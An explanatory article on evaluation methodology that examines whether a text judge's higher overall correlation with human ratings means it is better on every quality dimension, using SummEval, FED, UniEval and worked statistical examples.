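# Does higher overall correlation with human judgements mean a judge is better on every fine-grained quality dimension?

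## Text judges, quality dimensions and agreement with human ratings

An automatic judge of text is a model or metric that scores writing in place of a human rater. Researchers check a judge by comparing its scores with human scores for the same texts, and they usually rank judges by a single average or overall correlation. A higher correlation does not necessarily mean that a judge is better on every quality people rate, such as coherence or factual accuracy, because an average can rise while one of its components falls. Ruling that out requires comparing the judges' correlations on each quality separately.

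Comparisons of large language models (LLMs) as judges turn up such cases readily. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, set eleven LLMs against human raters on 20 datasets. Among the six models that most reliably gave usable answers, GPT-4o had the highest correlation averaged over the datasets with graded ratings (0.50), but two open-weight Mixtral models correlated best with people on coherence and consistency. More recently, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, had twelve LLMs choose between pairs of responses on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Gemini-2.5-Pro came first on the average of the five, with 49.4 against 46.5 for Qwen3-32B, yet on overall quality Qwen3-32B led by 51.0 to 49.1. (The unit is macro-F1, a percentage that gives equal weight to each possible verdict, and not a correlation,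 but the arithmetic of averages is the same.)

### From word counts to prompted models

ROUGE, for years the default metric for summaries, counts the words and phrases that a generated summary shares with a human-written one. BLEU does much the same for translation. These counts work badly when many different answers are good, as in conversation. Mehri and Eskenazi (2020), in *USR*, made a string of the ten most common tokens in a dialogue dataset, words like "the" and "of" plus some punctuation, and used it as the reply to everything. It scored 3.6 points higher on word overlap than a trained dialogue model.

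Researchers then trained neural networks to do the scoring. The judge UniEval, which Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation*, is a typical case from before the present LLMs. It is a fine-tuned version of T5, a small model by today's standards, and it answers yes-or-no questions such as "Is this a coherent summary to the document?" The score is the probability of "Yes" as a share of the two answers:

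score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

Human ratings are too expensive to collect in the quantities that training needs, so Zhong and colleagues made their own examples. They used human-written summaries as good texts and made bad texts by damaging the good ones, for instance by shuffling a few words to spoil fluency or swapping a name to spoil factual accuracy.

Many judges today are general-purpose LLMs given a prompt. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) describes this practice, "LLM-as-a-judge", as using one language model to evaluate another's outputs, typically with criteria or a rubric. G-Eval, an early and widely copied example from 2023, gave GPT-4 explicit criteria and a form to fill in, but no human-written reference text to compare against.

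### Why people rate several dimensions

A dimension is a named quality that people rate separately from others. The usual reason for rating qualities separately, given by Li and Chaturvedi (2026) in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, is that a fluent summary with factual errors and a factually correct but clumsily written one can receive the same overall score, though they need quite different repairs.

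*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) defines the four standard dimensions of summary quality. Coherence is how well the sentences together form an organised whole. Consistency is factual agreement with the source document, so an invented fact counts against it. Fluency is the quality of individual sentences, including their grammar and formatting. Relevance is the selection of important content, without padding or repetition. Work on dialogue adds informativeness, which *FineD-Eval* (Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues, 2022) defines by whether the system provides unique and non-generic information, so a chatbot that answers "That's nice" to everything may be fluent but uninformative.

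A summary can score high on one quality dimension and low on another. Fabbri and colleagues print an example, generated from a news story about a guard at Buckingham Palace who slipped on a manhole cover while a tourist filmed him. In the summary, the tourist's name is followed by "he lost his footing", as if the tourist had fallen, and the incident "was caught on a manhole cover". Nearly every sentence reads well. On a scale from 1 to 5, three experts gave the summary an average of 4.7 for fluency and 2.0 for consistency. Another summary of the same story has its facts right but repeats words ("caught on camera camera camera"), and it received 1.7 for fluency and 5.0 for consistency. Averaged over all four dimensions, the first summary scores about 3.3 and the second about 3.6.

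The same name can cover different qualities in different datasets. A summary is consistent if it agrees with its source, while a chatbot is consistent if it does not contradict itself during a conversation. Coherence in a single chatbot reply means roughly that the reply is a valid continuation of the conversation. A judge's results on "coherence" in two datasets may therefore reflect different skills.

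### Three correlation coefficients

The basic measurement is the per-dimension correlation, which is the correlation between a judge's scores and human ratings on the same dimension. Researchers use three coefficients for it, all of which run from −1 (exactly opposite) through 0 (no relation) to +1 (perfect agreement).

Pearson's r measures how nearly the two sets of scores lie on a straight line. Write x₁, …, xₙ for the judge's scores, y₁, …, yₙ for the human ratings and x̄, ȳ for their means. Then

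r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

Spearman's ρ discards the sizes of the scores and keeps their order. It is Pearson's r computed on ranks. If no two texts tie, and dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of text i, the formula simplifies to

ρ = 1 − 6Σdᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

Kendall's τ compares the texts two at a time. A pair is concordant if judge and humans put the same text of the two ahead, and discordant if they disagree. With C concordant and D discordant pairs and no ties,

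τ = (C − D) / [n(n − 1)/2]

Ties are common because an LLM scoring on a whole-number scale from 1 to 5 can assign only five different scores. The usual variant, τ_b, replaces the denominator with √[(C + D + Tₓ)(C + D + Tᵧ)], where Tₓ is the number of pairs tied only in the judge's scores and Tᵧ is the number tied only in the human ratings.

Take five invented summaries with human ratings for coherence and a judge's scores between 0 and 1.

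| Text | Human rating | Judge's score | Human rank | Judge's rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.7 | 0.20 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2.3 | 0.45 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3.0 | 0.35 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| D | 4.3 | 0.90 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 5.0 | 0.80 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences sum to 4, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24) = 0.80. The judge swapped B with C and D with E, so two of the ten pairs are discordant and τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.60. Pearson's r for the same scores is higher, at 0.91, because both swaps involve texts with fairly close scores. All three figures describe the same judge, so a τ of 0.60 from one paper cannot be compared with a ρ of 0.80 from another.

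Adding 0.1 to every score leaves r, ρ and τ unchanged, so none of them can reveal that a judge is uniformly too generous. If a judge orders every text correctly but squeezes its scores together at the top of the scale, ρ and τ are perfect but r is not. However, *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020), on metrics for natural language generation, points out that many pairs of systems differ very little in quality, and that ρ and τ heavily penalize a metric for ordering such pairs wrongly. For that reason, the main annual contest for translation metrics switched to Pearson's r in 2014 for comparing whole systems.

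### Within each document or over all texts

The coefficient is only half of the choice. In a typical dataset N systems each write an output for the same M inputs, so the scores form a grid. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, set out the common ways of reducing the grid to one figure. With c for any of the three coefficients, xᵢⱼ for the judge's score and zᵢⱼ for the human rating of system i's output on input j, the two that matter most here are

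global: c(all N × M values of xᵢⱼ, all N × M values of zᵢⱼ)

input level: (1/M) Σⱼ c(x₁ⱼ, …, x_Nⱼ ; z₁ⱼ, …, z_Nⱼ)

Global correlation is calculated over all the texts together. Input-level correlation, which papers on summarisation usually call summary-level, is calculated separately for each source document, over the texts that share it, and then averaged across documents.

Input-level and pooled correlations can disagree completely. Suppose people rate three summaries of one article 4, 4.5 and 5, and the judge gives them 5, 4.5 and 4. For a second article, the human ratings are 1, 1.5 and 2, and the judge's scores are 2, 1.5 and 1. The judge reverses the human order within each article, so the input-level correlation is −1. Pearson's r across all six summaries is still 0.86, because both the judge and the people rate the first article's summaries higher than the second's. Despite its high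 pooled correlation, this judge is a poor choice for picking the best of several summaries of one document.

There is also a system-level correlation, which averages each system's scores over all inputs and then correlates the N averages. (The remaining option, item level, computes a correlation for each system across the inputs and averages those.) Fabbri and colleagues used the system level, with Kendall's τ, to test older metrics. In their results, CHRF, which counts shared runs of characters, has a slightly higher average correlation over the four dimensions than METEOR, which aligns words (0.49 to 0.48), but it is not better on all of them. CHRF is ahead on coherence (0.40 to 0.24) and relevance, while METEOR is ahead on consistency (0.63 to 0.53) and fluency (0.61 to 0.46). Each correlation is based on fewer than twenty data points, one per system.

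Gao and colleagues scored 32 metrics, 18 of them LLM set-ups, with all twelve combinations of level and coefficient. On SummEval, no two combinations ranked the metrics identically, and changing the level affected the ranking more than changing the coefficient. They also repeatedly split the inputs of each of 30 datasets in half and checked whether the two halves ranked the metrics alike. Global Pearson was the most consistent, with an average agreement of 0.77 between halves, against 0.49 for system-level Spearman. Consistency is an advantage, but the six-summary example shows that a consistent correlation may still measure the wrong thing.

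### SummEval, Topical-Chat and FED

SummEval consists of 100 news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, each with summaries from 16 systems of 2017 to 2019. Three experts and five crowd workers rated all 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The experts had written papers or a thesis on summarisation, and they reconsidered their largest disagreements in a second round. The crowd workers' averages had almost no correlation with the experts' and hardly differed from one dimension to another, so Fabbri and colleagues used only the expert ratings to test metrics. In the expert ratings, all but three of the systems average above 4.6 out of 5 on consistency, which leaves few differences for any judge to detect.

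Topical-Chat is a collection of conversations about given facts. The ratings usually called Topical-Chat come from Mehri and Eskenazi, who drew 60 conversation contexts from the collection and gathered six responses to each. Four came from one model under different settings, one was the original human reply, and one was a new reply written by a person. Six dialogue researchers rated the responses, with three rating each one. They judged whether it was understandable, natural, interesting, a valid continuation and a good use of the given fact, then rated its overall quality separately rather than averaging their other ratings. Zhong and colleagues renamed the five qualities understandability, naturalness, engagingness, coherence and groundedness, and most later work uses those names. The human replies scored higher than the model's on every quality, often by a wide margin, so a judge can achieve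 some correlation on this dataset just by telling human writing from machine writing.

FED (fine-grained evaluation of dialog) contains human ratings of whole conversations. For *Unsupervised Evaluation of Interactive Dialog with DialoGPT*, Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) had five crowd workers rate each conversation that a person had held with the chatbot Meena, the chatbot Mitsuku or another person. They report 124 conversations, but Zhang and colleagues and others who use the data count 125. Of the eleven dimensions, four concern how well the conversation hangs together (coherence, consistency, understanding of the user, recovery from errors) and four concern what the replies contribute (informativeness, depth of topic, diversity, inquisitiveness). The other three are likability, flexibility and the rater's overall impression. Most dimensions have three-point scales. Before averaging, Mehri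 and Eskenazi dropped the rating furthest from the mean if it was more than half a standard deviation away, which removes one rating whenever the five disagree at all. This inflates the agreement between raters, which is what a judge's correlation is usually compared with. The conversations have no shared sources to group them by, so the correlation is computed over all of them together.

### Getting scores on several dimensions

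The most direct approach is to train a separate model for each dimension, using only examples for that dimension. Joint training uses the examples for all dimensions to train one model at the same time. Zhang and colleagues built both kinds for dialogue, one with three separate models and the other with a shared text encoder that feeds three small output layers. In sequential training, one model learns the dimensions in turn. Zhong and colleagues trained their summary judge on coherence, then fluency, consistency and relevance, and at each step mixed in a small portion of the earlier examples so that the model would not lose what it had learned.

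An LLM judge needs no such training, but the person who writes the prompt faces a similar choice. *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT* (2023) puts short definitions of all four SummEval dimensions in one prompt template. The alternative is one call per dimension, which costs more. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate calls as its main method, citing the halo effect, in which a general impression or another dimension influences the score for the one being judged. The evidence that separation helps is mixed. Mikhailov and colleagues compared the two methods and found that separate calls made little difference on average when the judges gave only verdicts. When the judges also had to write out their reasons, all twelve agreed less with people if they scored the criteria separately.

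## What "overall agreement" measures and what follows when it rises

A judge's reported "overall" agreement with people may be any of four numbers. It may be the mean of the per-dimension correlations or the correlation with a separate human rating of overall quality. Some researchers instead sum each text's scores across the dimensions and correlate the judge's totals with the human totals, while others pool the scores from all dimensions and compute a single correlation. Readers often have to work out which number a paper reports. Gao and colleagues found that some studies do not clearly describe the correlation they used, particularly how they grouped the scores. The four numbers can rank the same two judges differently. Each can also rise while a judge gets worse on some dimension, though through a different mechanism.

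### The mean of the per-dimension correlations

Suppose a new judge replaces an old one and the mean over k dimensions rises by D. The gains and losses on the separate dimensions then sum to kD. If one dimension falls by d, the others must gain

kD + d

in total, and the mean imposes no other condition. With four dimensions and a rise of 0.02 in the mean, one dimension can fall by 0.10 as long as the other three gain 0.18 between them, or 0.06 each.

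Two current models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, show the pattern. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had both models score SummEval summaries and compared the scores with the median expert rating on 320 of them. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for systematic disagreement.

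| Dimension | Gemma 3 | Qwen 3.5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.500 | 0.590 | +0.090 |
| Consistency | 0.639 | 0.532 | −0.107 |
| Fluency | −0.419 | −0.106 | +0.313 |
| Relevance | 0.480 | 0.521 | +0.041 |
| Mean | 0.300 | 0.384 | +0.084 |

Here kD is 0.337, and adding the loss of 0.107 gives the combined gain of the other three dimensions, 0.444. Most of that gain comes from fluency, where both judges disagree with the experts but Qwen 3.5 disagrees less. Haldar and colleagues suspect that their prompt contributed to this disagreement, because it asks for text without formatting problems and SummEval's summaries are all in lower case. Without fluency, the mean rises only from 0.540 to 0.548. Someone who chose Qwen 3.5 for its higher mean, but needed to catch invented facts in summaries, would have the judge that agreed less with experts on that dimension.

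Even a much larger rise in the mean can come with a fall on one dimension. Haldar and colleagues also trained probes, small classifiers that predict the expert ratings from a model's internal activations. For Gemma 3, replacing the model's reported scores with the probes' predictions nearly doubles the mean, from 0.30 to 0.58. But consistency falls from 0.639 to 0.557, a loss of about two and a half times the standard deviation they estimated for it.

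A large enough rise in the mean can by itself rule out a loss on any dimension, because no correlation exceeds 1 and gains on the other dimensions are therefore limited. If a judge starts at 0.5 on each of four dimensions, three of them can gain at most 1.5 in total. The mean must therefore rise by at least 0.375 to guarantee that the fourth has not fallen. If noise in the human ratings keeps every correlation below 0.7, a rise of 0.15 is enough.

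### The correlation with a separate overall rating

Human raters often give an overall rating as well as the separate ones, such as the "overall impression" in FED. What a judge's correlation with this rating measures depends on what the raters had in mind when they gave it. Let O be the overall rating, y₁ to y_k the ratings on the dimensions and S a judge's single score for the text, all rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Write the overall rating as a weighted sum of the others plus a remainder e, which stands for whatever else the raters cared about:

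O = w₁y₁ + … + w_k y_k + e

It follows that

corr(S, O) = w₁ corr(S, y₁) + … + w_k corr(S, y_k) + cov(S, e)

So the judge's correlation with the overall rating is a weighted sum of its correlations with the dimensions, plus a term for the remainder. The weights reflect the raters' priorities, which may differ from those of whoever uses the judge.

Suppose raters of a chatbot put a weight of 0.7 on informativeness and 0.2 on coherence. In a new version of the judge, the correlation with informativeness ratings rises by 0.05, the correlation with coherence ratings falls by 0.10, and the remainder is unchanged. The judge's correlation with the overall rating then rises by 0.035 − 0.020 = 0.015, even though the mean of the two correlations falls by 0.025. The remainder can have a stronger effect. If raters like friendly chatbots and no dimension covers friendliness, a judge that starts to reward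 friendliness can correlate better with the overall rating while correlating worse with the ratings on every dimension.

The dialogue judge FineD-Eval has two versions, one made of separate models and one jointly trained. Each averages its three scores into one number, which Zhang and colleagues correlated with every human rating in FED. The jointly trained version has a higher Spearman's ρ than the separate models with the overall impression (0.662 vs. 0.655), topic depth (0.662 vs. 0.612) and informativeness (0.668 vs. 0.642). Its correlation is lower for coherence (0.577 vs. 0.583) and understanding of the user (0.574 vs. 0.595), but losses this small could easily be noise in a sample of 125 conversations.

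Zhang and colleagues report averages of 0.603 and 0.618 for the two versions. These averages include the overall impression as one of eight ratings, so they mix two kinds of overall agreement, one on the overall impression itself and one averaged across the other seven ratings. Without the overall impression, the averages are 0.595 and 0.612.

The weighted-sum formula applies to judges that produce one score per text. Many LLM judges give an overall score as well as a score for each dimension. For these judges, the link between overall agreement and agreement on each dimension is even weaker, because a change of prompt can bring the overall score closer to human judgements while the dimension scores stay the same or get worse.

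### The correlation between summed scores

Teachers who grade with a rubric usually add up the points, and studies of automatic grading often do the same before they measure agreement. (Averaging the points for each text gives the same correlation as adding them.) To see what a correlation between totals contains, take two dimensions and rescale all scores to mean 0 and variance 1. Let x₁ and x₂ be the judge's scores and y₁ and y₂ the human ratings. Write r₁₁ and r₂₂ for the judge's correlations with people on the same dimension, and r₁₂ and r₂₁ for the cross-correlations, such as that between the judge's coherence score and the human fluency rating. Let p be the correlation between the judge's own two scores and q the correlation between the two human ratings. The covariance of the totals is the sum of the four separate covariances:

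cov(x₁ + x₂, y₁ + y₂) = r₁₁ + r₂₂ + r₁₂ + r₂₁

The variances of the totals are 2 + 2p for the judge and 2 + 2q for the humans. Dividing the covariance by the square root of their product gives

R = (r₁₁ + r₂₂ + r₁₂ + r₂₁) / (2√[(1 + p)(1 + q)])

Half of the terms in the numerator do not measure agreement on the same dimension. The two invented judges below illustrate a possible effect of this when the human dimensions are correlated at q = 0.5.

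| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation on dimension 1 (r₁₁) | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Correlation on dimension 2 (r₂₂) | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Each cross-correlation (r₁₂, r₂₁) | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Correlation between the judge's two scores (p) | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Mean of the per-dimension correlations | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation between summed scores (R) | 0.53 | 0.58 |

For judge A the formula gives 1.6/3.00, and for judge B it gives 1.9/3.29. Judge B is worse by 0.10 on the first dimension and no better on average, yet its totals agree more closely with the human totals. The improvement comes entirely from the cross-correlations, because B's two scores resemble each other and each correlates almost equally with both human ratings.

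Subtracting the scores instead of adding them shows what B loses. The difference x₁ − x₂ indicates which dimension a text is stronger on. Its correlation with the human difference is 0.40 for judge A and only 0.16 for judge B. A is therefore much better for someone who wants to know what to fix in a draft.

The share of cross-correlations grows quickly with the number of dimensions. A sum over k dimensions contains k correlations on the same dimension and k(k − 1) cross-correlations, which gives 4 and 12 for SummEval, and 11 and 110 for FED. If researchers add up raw scores without rescaling them, dimensions with a wide spread also have more influence on the total. SummEval's near-maximum consistency ratings therefore have little effect on how the totals rank most systems, and a judge could lose much of its agreement on consistency while its agreement on totals barely falls.

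When a rubric has many items, each one has little effect on the overall score. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of LLMs as graders of students' written answers, averages nearly all of a rubric's criteria into one score per student. On two of its medical tasks, coherence is one of about twenty criteria, so a grader could score coherence at random and barely change the overall score.

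Total scores also tend to agree better than scores on individual criteria, because errors on different criteria partly cancel out. If a judge's score on each of four dimensions correlates at 0.4 with human ratings of that dimension and at 0.3 with human ratings of the others, and the correlations among the judge's scores and among the human ratings are all 0.5, then the summed scores correlate at 0.52. The gap was larger among human readers grading Korean essays in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), whose intraclass correlation was 0.821 for the total score but 0.405 for creativity of content and 0.231 for natural Korean phrasing. *Designing Reliable LLM-Assisted Rubric Scoring for Constructed Responses* (2026) reports that an AI grader of physics exams agreed with instructors overall about as well as the instructors agreed with each other. Agreement was lower on criteria that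 called for long procedures or interpretation, which instructors also found harder to grade consistently. A judge can therefore agree well with people on total scores but poorly on the criterion a user needs.

### One correlation over all dimensions pooled

Pooling treats each score on each dimension as a separate data point, so 100 texts with four ratings each yield 400 points. The pooled correlation therefore reflects differences between the dimensions' average ratings, which per-dimension correlations do not. If people generally rate fluency higher than coherence, a judge that does the same gets a higher pooled correlation, even if its scores don't separate fluent texts from clumsy ones.

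In an invented example, people score four texts 2, 2, 3 and 3 for coherence and 4, 4, 5 and 5 for fluency. Judge C ranks the texts perfectly on both dimensions but uses the same range of scores for each. Judge D uses the right range for each dimension, but its scores don't distinguish better texts from worse ones.

| | Coherence scores | Fluency scores | Pearson's r within each dimension | Pooled r |
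|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 2, 2, 3, 3 | 4, 4, 5, 5 | | |
| Judge C | 3, 3, 4, 4 | 3, 3, 4, 4 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Judge D | 2, 3, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 4, 5 | 0.00 | 0.80 |

Replacing C with D raises the pooled correlation from 0.45 to 0.80 but eliminates all agreement on both fluency and coherence. D's 0.80 comes entirely from the two-point gap between the average fluency and coherence ratings. Subtracting each dimension's average from its scores before pooling would lower D's correlation to 0 and raise C's to 1.

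The six summaries in the previous section showed the same effect, with articles as the groups instead of dimensions. Statisticians call this conflict between pooled data and the groups within it Simpson's paradox, and it also occurs in real data. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), a study of LLMs that grade exam questions, identifies an instance in its analysis of answer length.

Pooling can also make a judge look worse than it is. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and sixteen managers rate responses to ten business scenarios on four dimensions. They report an overall Spearman's ρ of 0.715 over the forty pairs of scores, which is lower than the mean of 0.761 for the four dimensions taken separately. Within the dimensions, ρ was 0.915 for justification quality,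 0.898 for respecting the task's constraints, 0.700 for agreement with the decision and 0.530 for actionability.

The pooled figure is probably lower because Claude and the managers disagreed about which dimensions deserved high marks. Claude's average was lowest for respecting constraints (3.20 out of 5), where the managers' average was highest (4.66). A new prompt that only shifted Claude's averages towards the managers' could raise the pooled figure without improving how Claude ranks responses within any dimension. The four separate correlations are rough, though, because each is based on only ten responses.

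### Dominance

When people call one judge better than another without qualification, they usually want to claim that it dominates the other. A judge dominates another if its correlation with human judgements is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one.

If the new judge dominates the old one, it has the higher weighted mean whatever positive weights someone's priorities assign to the dimensions. But if it is worse on even one dimension, a weighted mean that puts enough weight on that dimension will rank it below the old judge. The ordinary mean is only one choice of weights, with every dimension counted equally.

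A judge with higher average agreement than another often does not score higher on every dimension. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Dual-Perspective NLG Meta-Evaluation Framework with Automatic Benchmark and Better Interpretability*, tested sixteen LLM judges on summaries into which another LLM had inserted errors. They estimated the proper rating of each summary by comparing it with summaries on which people and strong LLMs had agreed, and they measured agreement with a weighted κ, which penalises large errors more than small ones. Nine of the judges were general-purpose models. Among the 36 possible pairs of these nine, the judge with the higher average scored higher on all four dimensions in only 11.

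That is more than the four or five pairs we would expect if the four comparisons in each pair were independent coin tosses, so a higher average is weak evidence of dominance. Some of the exceptions are tiny and may be noise, but others are larger. For example, Qwen-2.5-72B had a higher average than GPT-4o mini (0.769 to 0.650) but a lower score on relevance (0.733 to 0.781).

Conversely, a judge that dominates another always has a higher mean, but not necessarily a higher value of the other three numbers. Judge C dominates judge D but has a lower pooled correlation. For summed scores, suppose we raise judge A's correlation on the second dimension from 0.4 to 0.5 and lower both cross-correlations from 0.3 to 0.2. The modified judge dominates A, but its summed-score correlation is 0.50, down from 0.53. A researcher who picked judges by their totals would reject the modified judge, even though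 it is better on the second dimension and no worse on the first.

### What the inference leaves out

The step from a higher overall number to a better judge looks like this when written out:

1. The new judge has higher overall agreement with people than the old judge.
2. Therefore, the new judge is better on every dimension.

Even if both judges' numbers are of the same kind and come from the same texts, the conclusion does not follow. To reach it in the sense that matters for choosing a judge, one needs at least four more premises:

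- The gains reach every dimension.
- The comparison on each dimension is with the best alternative for that dimension.
- Each per-dimension correlation reflects agreement about its own dimension.
- The differences exceed noise.

It usually takes little work to check whether the gains reach every dimension, because anyone who has computed a mean, a sum or a pooled correlation already has the scores for each one. A study that collected only an overall rating lacks these scores and cannot support any claim about individual dimensions. If the check shows gains on every dimension, the overall number adds no further evidence that the judge improved on each.

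How a judge compares with the best alternative depends partly on the data and partly on which judges someone decides to count as alternatives. In the results of Hu and colleagues, CompassJudger-32B had the highest average on summaries and led on consistency and relevance, but Themis-8B was ahead of it on coherence (0.797 to 0.782) and Qwen-2.5-72B on fluency (0.786 to 0.705). Which of these judges count as alternatives depends on the job, what they cost, and whether running several is practical.

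How judges rank on a single quality dimension can change completely with the task. Hu and colleagues also gave the judges pairs of texts that differed by one inserted error and checked whether the text without the error got the higher score. Themis-8B, the best of the sixteen judges at rating coherence, was the worst at this test of coherence, with 37% correct.

A score's correlation with human ratings on one dimension also doesn't show whether the score measures that dimension specifically. Judge B's first score correlates at 0.50 with the human ratings on the first dimension and at 0.45 with those on the second. Much of its apparent skill on the first dimension may therefore come from tracking general quality, the part of the ratings that all dimensions share. FineD-Eval's combined score shows the problem more clearly, because the same score correlates at 0.58 with coherence and at 0.67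 with informativeness. Determining what such a score measures requires its correlations with the human ratings on the other dimensions, which papers that report one overall number leave out.

Finally, whether a difference counts as noise depends on how much it would vary from one sample of texts to another, which the data determine, and on how much doubt researchers choose to accept, usually through a significance test. The human ratings are also uncertain. SummEval averages the ratings of three experts, which produces in-between values such as 1⅓. Hu and colleagues had people compare summaries with neighbouring averages, such as 1 and 1⅓, and the new verdicts matched the old order in only 42% of pairs, compared with 88% for summaries a full point apart. A judge can therefore gain or lose correlation on a dimension because of pairs of texts that people themselves cannot reliably put in order.

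## One jointly trained judge against a specialist for each dimension

Researchers who want to measure how much joint training weakens a judge on coherence need a second judge that starts from the same model and is trained only to score coherence. Zhong and colleagues trained such specialists when they built UniEval in 2022, one for each of SummEval's four dimensions. Later papers rarely include this comparison, and its results show how much the assessment of a judge depends on the baseline it is compared with.

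### How the UniEval judges learned

Every version of UniEval is a T5-large model that uses the yes-or-no scoring described earlier. Before training the model on summary quality, Zhong and colleagues trained it on about 185,000 yes-or-no questions from other tasks. These included whether one passage follows from another, whether a sentence opens a given news article and whether a sentence is grammatical.

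They then made 30,000 examples for each dimension, half of them good summaries and half damaged ones. The type of damage depended on the dimension:

- For coherence, they replaced one sentence with a sentence from a similar summary.
- For consistency, they swapped words for their opposites, changed numbers or names, or cut out part of a sentence.
- For fluency, they repeated, deleted or shuffled a short run of words.
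- For relevance, they replaced several sentences instead of one.

Creating bad training examples by deleting phrases is easy, but Zhong and colleagues point out that deleting an unimportant phrase can leave a perfectly fluent sentence that is still labelled as bad. The model's input also varies by question. It gets the source document for coherence and consistency, a human-written summary for relevance, and only the text being judged for fluency.

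They used these examples to train the four specialists, a joint judge and a sequential judge. Each new step of the sequential training also included 20% of the examples from the earlier dimensions, a technique called replay.

### Results on SummEval

The figures below are input-level Spearman correlations with the expert ratings.

| Training | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Mean |
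|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four specialists, each on its own dimension | 0.546 | 0.472 | 0.433 | 0.463 | 0.479 |
| Joint training | 0.495 | 0.435 | 0.419 | 0.424 | 0.443 |
| Sequential training with replay | 0.575 | 0.446 | 0.449 | 0.426 | 0.474 |

The joint judge is below the specialists on all four dimensions. The gap is largest for coherence (0.051) and smallest for fluency (0.014).

The sequential judge almost matches the specialists on average, but differs from them on each dimension. It is ahead by 0.029 on coherence and 0.016 on fluency, and behind by 0.026 on consistency and 0.037 on relevance.

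Zhong and colleagues report one figure per judge, with no range over repeated training runs, so it is hard to know how much of a gap like 0.014 would remain if the judges were retrained. The regimes also differ in the amount of training as well as the order of the examples. Joint training ran for one to three passes over the data, while sequential training ran for between 0.2 and 2 passes on each dimension.

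The specialists owe part of their accuracy to training on related tasks, so the results don't show that training on other material is harmful in itself. When Zhong and colleagues removed the training questions about whether one passage follows from another, the consistency specialist fell from 0.472 to 0.417. Without the questions about opening sentences, the coherence specialist fell from 0.546 to 0.498. The joint judge differs from the specialists in that it also learned the other three quality dimensions.

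### How the baseline changes the verdict

Whether UniEval looks like a success depends on what it replaces.

| Baseline | Baseline's mean | Joint judge (0.443) is ahead on | Sequential judge (0.474) is ahead on |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 0.385 | 4 of 4 dimensions | 4 of 4 |
| The relevance specialist, used for all four dimensions | 0.417 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Four specialists, each on its own dimension | 0.479 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

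BARTScore rates a text by the probability a language model assigns to it. It was the strongest earlier judge of summaries that could produce several scores. The paper's headline figure is the sequential judge's 23% higher correlation than BARTScore on summarisation. But BARTScore is an easy baseline to beat on separate dimensions, because Zhong and colleagues, following its designers, used the same BARTScore number for coherence, consistency and fluency, and a different one only for relevance.

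The other two baselines use the same four specialists in different ways. Zhong and colleagues tested each specialist on every dimension, including those it had not learned:

| Specialist trained on | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | **0.546** | 0.337 | 0.324 | 0.418 | 0.406 |
| Consistency | 0.176 | **0.472** | 0.366 | 0.176 | 0.298 |
| Fluency | 0.324 | 0.276 | **0.433** | 0.236 | 0.317 |
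| Relevance | 0.543 | 0.324 | 0.340 | **0.463** | 0.417 |

Write Rᵢⱼ for the correlation between the scores of the specialist for dimension i and the human ratings on dimension j. With k dimensions, there are two averages one might take:

one specialist on all dimensions: (Rᵢ₁ + Rᵢ₂ + … + Rᵢₖ) / k

each specialist on its own dimension: (R₁₁ + R₂₂ + … + Rₖₖ) / k

The average down the diagonal scores each specialist on the dimension it was trained for, so only that average shows what a user gives up by replacing all four specialists with one jointly trained model. The average along a row is the right figure for someone who can keep only one specialist and must use it for every dimension.

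Each specialist here is the best of the set on its own dimension, so the average of their scores on their own dimensions (the diagonal) is at least as high as any single specialist's average across all dimensions (a row). The best single specialist, the one for relevance, averages 0.061 below the diagonal, mainly because it judges consistency poorly (0.324, against 0.472 for the consistency specialist). Any new judge with a mean between 0.417 and 0.479 will score higher on average than the best single specialist but lower than the set used together. Both the joint and the sequential judge fall in that range.

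The paper's main table of results on summaries gives each specialist's average across all dimensions, and the joint judge's 0.443 is higher than any of those averages. The specialists average 0.479 when each is scored only on its own dimension, but a reader could easily miss this because the figure appears only in a separate table about the preparatory tasks.

The joint judge beats the relevance specialist only on consistency and fluency. It scores lower on relevance and also on coherence (0.495 against 0.543), even though the relevance specialist was trained on no coherence examples. The specialist probably does well on coherence because the bad examples for coherence and relevance differ only in how many sentences come from elsewhere.

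Transfer between other pairs of dimensions is much weaker. The consistency specialist's scores correlate at only 0.176 with coherence ratings and with relevance ratings. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025), a survey of judges that check reasoning, describes a similar mix of strong and weak transfer. Judging a step's logical validity and judging its coherence with previous steps transfer well to each other, but judges trained to recognise useful steps often fail to recognise valid ones. The survey also notes that researchers often use a single model for several criteria without showing that it transfers.

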